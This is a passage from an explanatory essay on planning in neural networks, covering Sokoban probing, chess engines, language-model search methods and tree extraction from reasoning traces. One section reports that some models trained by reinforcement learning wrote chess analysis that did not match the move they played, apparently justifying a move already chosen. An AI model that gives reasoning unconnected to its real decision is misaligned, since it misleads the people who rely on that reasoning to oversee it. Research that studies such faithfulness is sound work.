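The clearest case of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a single-player puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games that has no explicit model of the rules and no search program. Unlike Leela's policy network, it repeats its calculation several times per move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

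Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained this design on 8×8 levels with four boxes. They then used probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the network's activations than from the board alone. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

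To test whether these routes guide behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a longer one. The agent normally takes the short one. They changed the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never used" and the first square of the long route pointed the agent or box that way. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the longer route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers:

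| Forced change of plan | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent walks the longer way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box takes the longer way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Extra time improved the agent's plans. When the researchers made it stand still for five moves, it ran 15 more rounds of calculation, and the routes they decoded became steadily better predictions of what it later did. During training, extra time began to help the network solve more levels around when the probes could first read its plans well.

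Bush and colleagues also show the plans forming. The network extends several routes at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels it plans a short route that is blocked and replaces it with a longer one, or reassigns two boxes to different targets. This is closer to comparing alternative futures than anything found in Leela. But the evidence for this consists of selected examples, and the interventions show that plans affect behaviour, but not how the network chooses between them. Sokoban is also a single-player game, so the network never has to account for an opponent's best reply.

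### Could rules of thumb be enough?

A sceptic can accept most of these measurements and still doubt that chess networks calculate. Strong players know many tactical patterns that span several moves. Someone who has seen a knight sacrifice open a file for a rook will recall the rook move along with the sacrifice. A network that learned such patterns would pass the probing and patching tests, because the rook's landing square is part of the pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Networks can also use collections of heuristics for other tasks. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic that way, with no general algorithm.

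Weak play in unfamiliar positions fits this view, and *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports such a drop in Chess960. However, the network it tested isn't Leela, and a player that looked ahead but evaluated unusual positions poorly would also get worse. The falling success rate in longer forced mates is just as ambiguous. Longer patterns are rarer in training, but a network with a fixed number of layers would also run out of steps for looking ahead.

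Some components work in many settings, which is the best evidence that these networks are more than collections of patterns. In Leela, the same attention head links a capture to its follow-up on different squares and at different depths. The Sokoban network kept forming plans in levels unlike its training levels, including some where walls appeared or disappeared during play. A mechanism that chains familiar steps into new combinations is a form of lookahead, even if it recognises each step instead of calculating it. In Leela, this lookahead seems to extend a few plies along promising lines in sharp positions, and to be mixed with preferences that can override its result.

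### Three ways to use a language model

A language model can also play by writing down nothing but its next move. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, an OpenAI model from 2023 reached an estimated rating of about 1700 in this way. But language models can also use lookahead in the open, in three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What works out the future positions | What compares them |
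|---|---|---|
| The model writes variations before its move | The model | The model |
| A tree search calls the model | The model, or a program with the rules | The search program |
| The model writes code for the rules | That code | A search program |

In the second and third arrangements, the system performs an ordinary tree search even if the model itself never looks ahead.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the first two in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. The model has the architecture of a language model but can't hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes out the next position, the legal moves and a winning chance for each. It predicted the next chess position correctly at least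 99.6% of the time, even on random boards that could never occur in a game.

That accuracy allowed *external search*, in which MCTS uses the model for the rules as well as for the evaluations. If the model's output is malformed, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it. The estimated chess ratings were:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2988 |
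| With 500 simulations | 3131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish at its highest level, 2 seconds per move | 3474 |

The scale comes from a list for fast games, which the version with search would have been too slow to play, so only the differences within the table mean much. Search also helped in the other games. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points, though the baseline used a weaker method of turning the model's output into a score.

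For *internal search*, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on minimax trees written out as text, with values from Stockfish. The prompt set the depth and the number of moves to examine in each position. The model then wrote the whole tree and its final choice in one answer, without a separate program to track the search. It produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better with larger trees. In one position it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after writing out the lines it chose a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model does compare alternative futures here, but only because people trained it on examples of the procedure.

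The third arrangement suits games whose rules the model has only just been given. Code World Models, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, has a language model write functions that list the legal moves, calculate the next position and detect the end of the game. MCTS then runs on those functions. The study tested ten games, some of them newly invented, and in nine the method matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. A mistake in the code, such as a missing rule for *en passant*, would distort every search, but a tester can find it by replaying recorded games. Mistakes are harder to find this way when a model generates each position afresh.

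### Does the written analysis decide the move?

A model that writes variations may still choose its move on other grounds. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, from April 2026, examined how this depends on training. The researchers trained a general language model with 7 billion weights on chess examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without prescribing the reasoning behind them.

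Some versions first learned to state only the best move, while others learned to write a best line of four to six plies and the resulting change in the evaluation. Both kinds ended up about equally strong. After reinforcement learning, however, the best-move versions often wrote analysis that didn't match the move they played, while the best-line versions mostly stayed consistent, as judged by another language model. The researchers suggest that the best-move versions may have selected a move before writing anything and then produced a justification for it.

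They also tried training on alpha-beta search written out in English, with branches, values and pruned lines. Training on these texts alone made the model worse. After brief training, a small test model could predict 71% of the words and symbols in them with near certainty, compared with 24% for the best lines. Most of the text was stock phrasing, so it contained few chess decisions to learn from. Schultz and colleagues had more success with written trees, but they used a compact notation and a model that already played chess well.

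Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested general-purpose models on a less familiar game. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers analysed 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models, using another language model to turn each trace into a tree of the moves it mentioned.

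Models that wrote larger trees won more often. One model, run at two levels of effort, wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher level. But after the researchers controlled for how many first moves a model considered, the depth of its lines did not further help predict its results. On average, the deepest line in a tree was 1.8 plies long. Earlier researchers estimated that human players of this game look four to six plies ahead, though they inferred that depth from the players' moves.

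The researchers then compared two formulas for predicting each model's choice. One used minimax to back up values from the ends of the written lines, and the other scored only the position right after each first move. The second, shallow formula predicted better for every model they could fit. When the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the shallow formula was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. In the earlier chess example, a player that chooses the shallow way might write that Black can recapture the queen and still take the pawn.

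A direct test gave a similar answer. Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each one choose again:

| What remained of the analysis of the chosen move | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32–60% |
| Only paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences | 2.5–4.5% |
| Those and the deeper lines | 2.1–3.7% |

Removing the analysis of a rejected move changed the choice in at most 1.2% of cases. So the written analysis does affect the move, but the deeper lines add almost nothing. However, the paragraph about a first move may contain a conclusion that the model reached by writing out the deeper lines, in which case deleting those lines afterwards would make little difference.

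These results come from a single game. The tournament also included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the analysis of written trees excluded them. The models it covered, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which may make better use of the lines of play they write.
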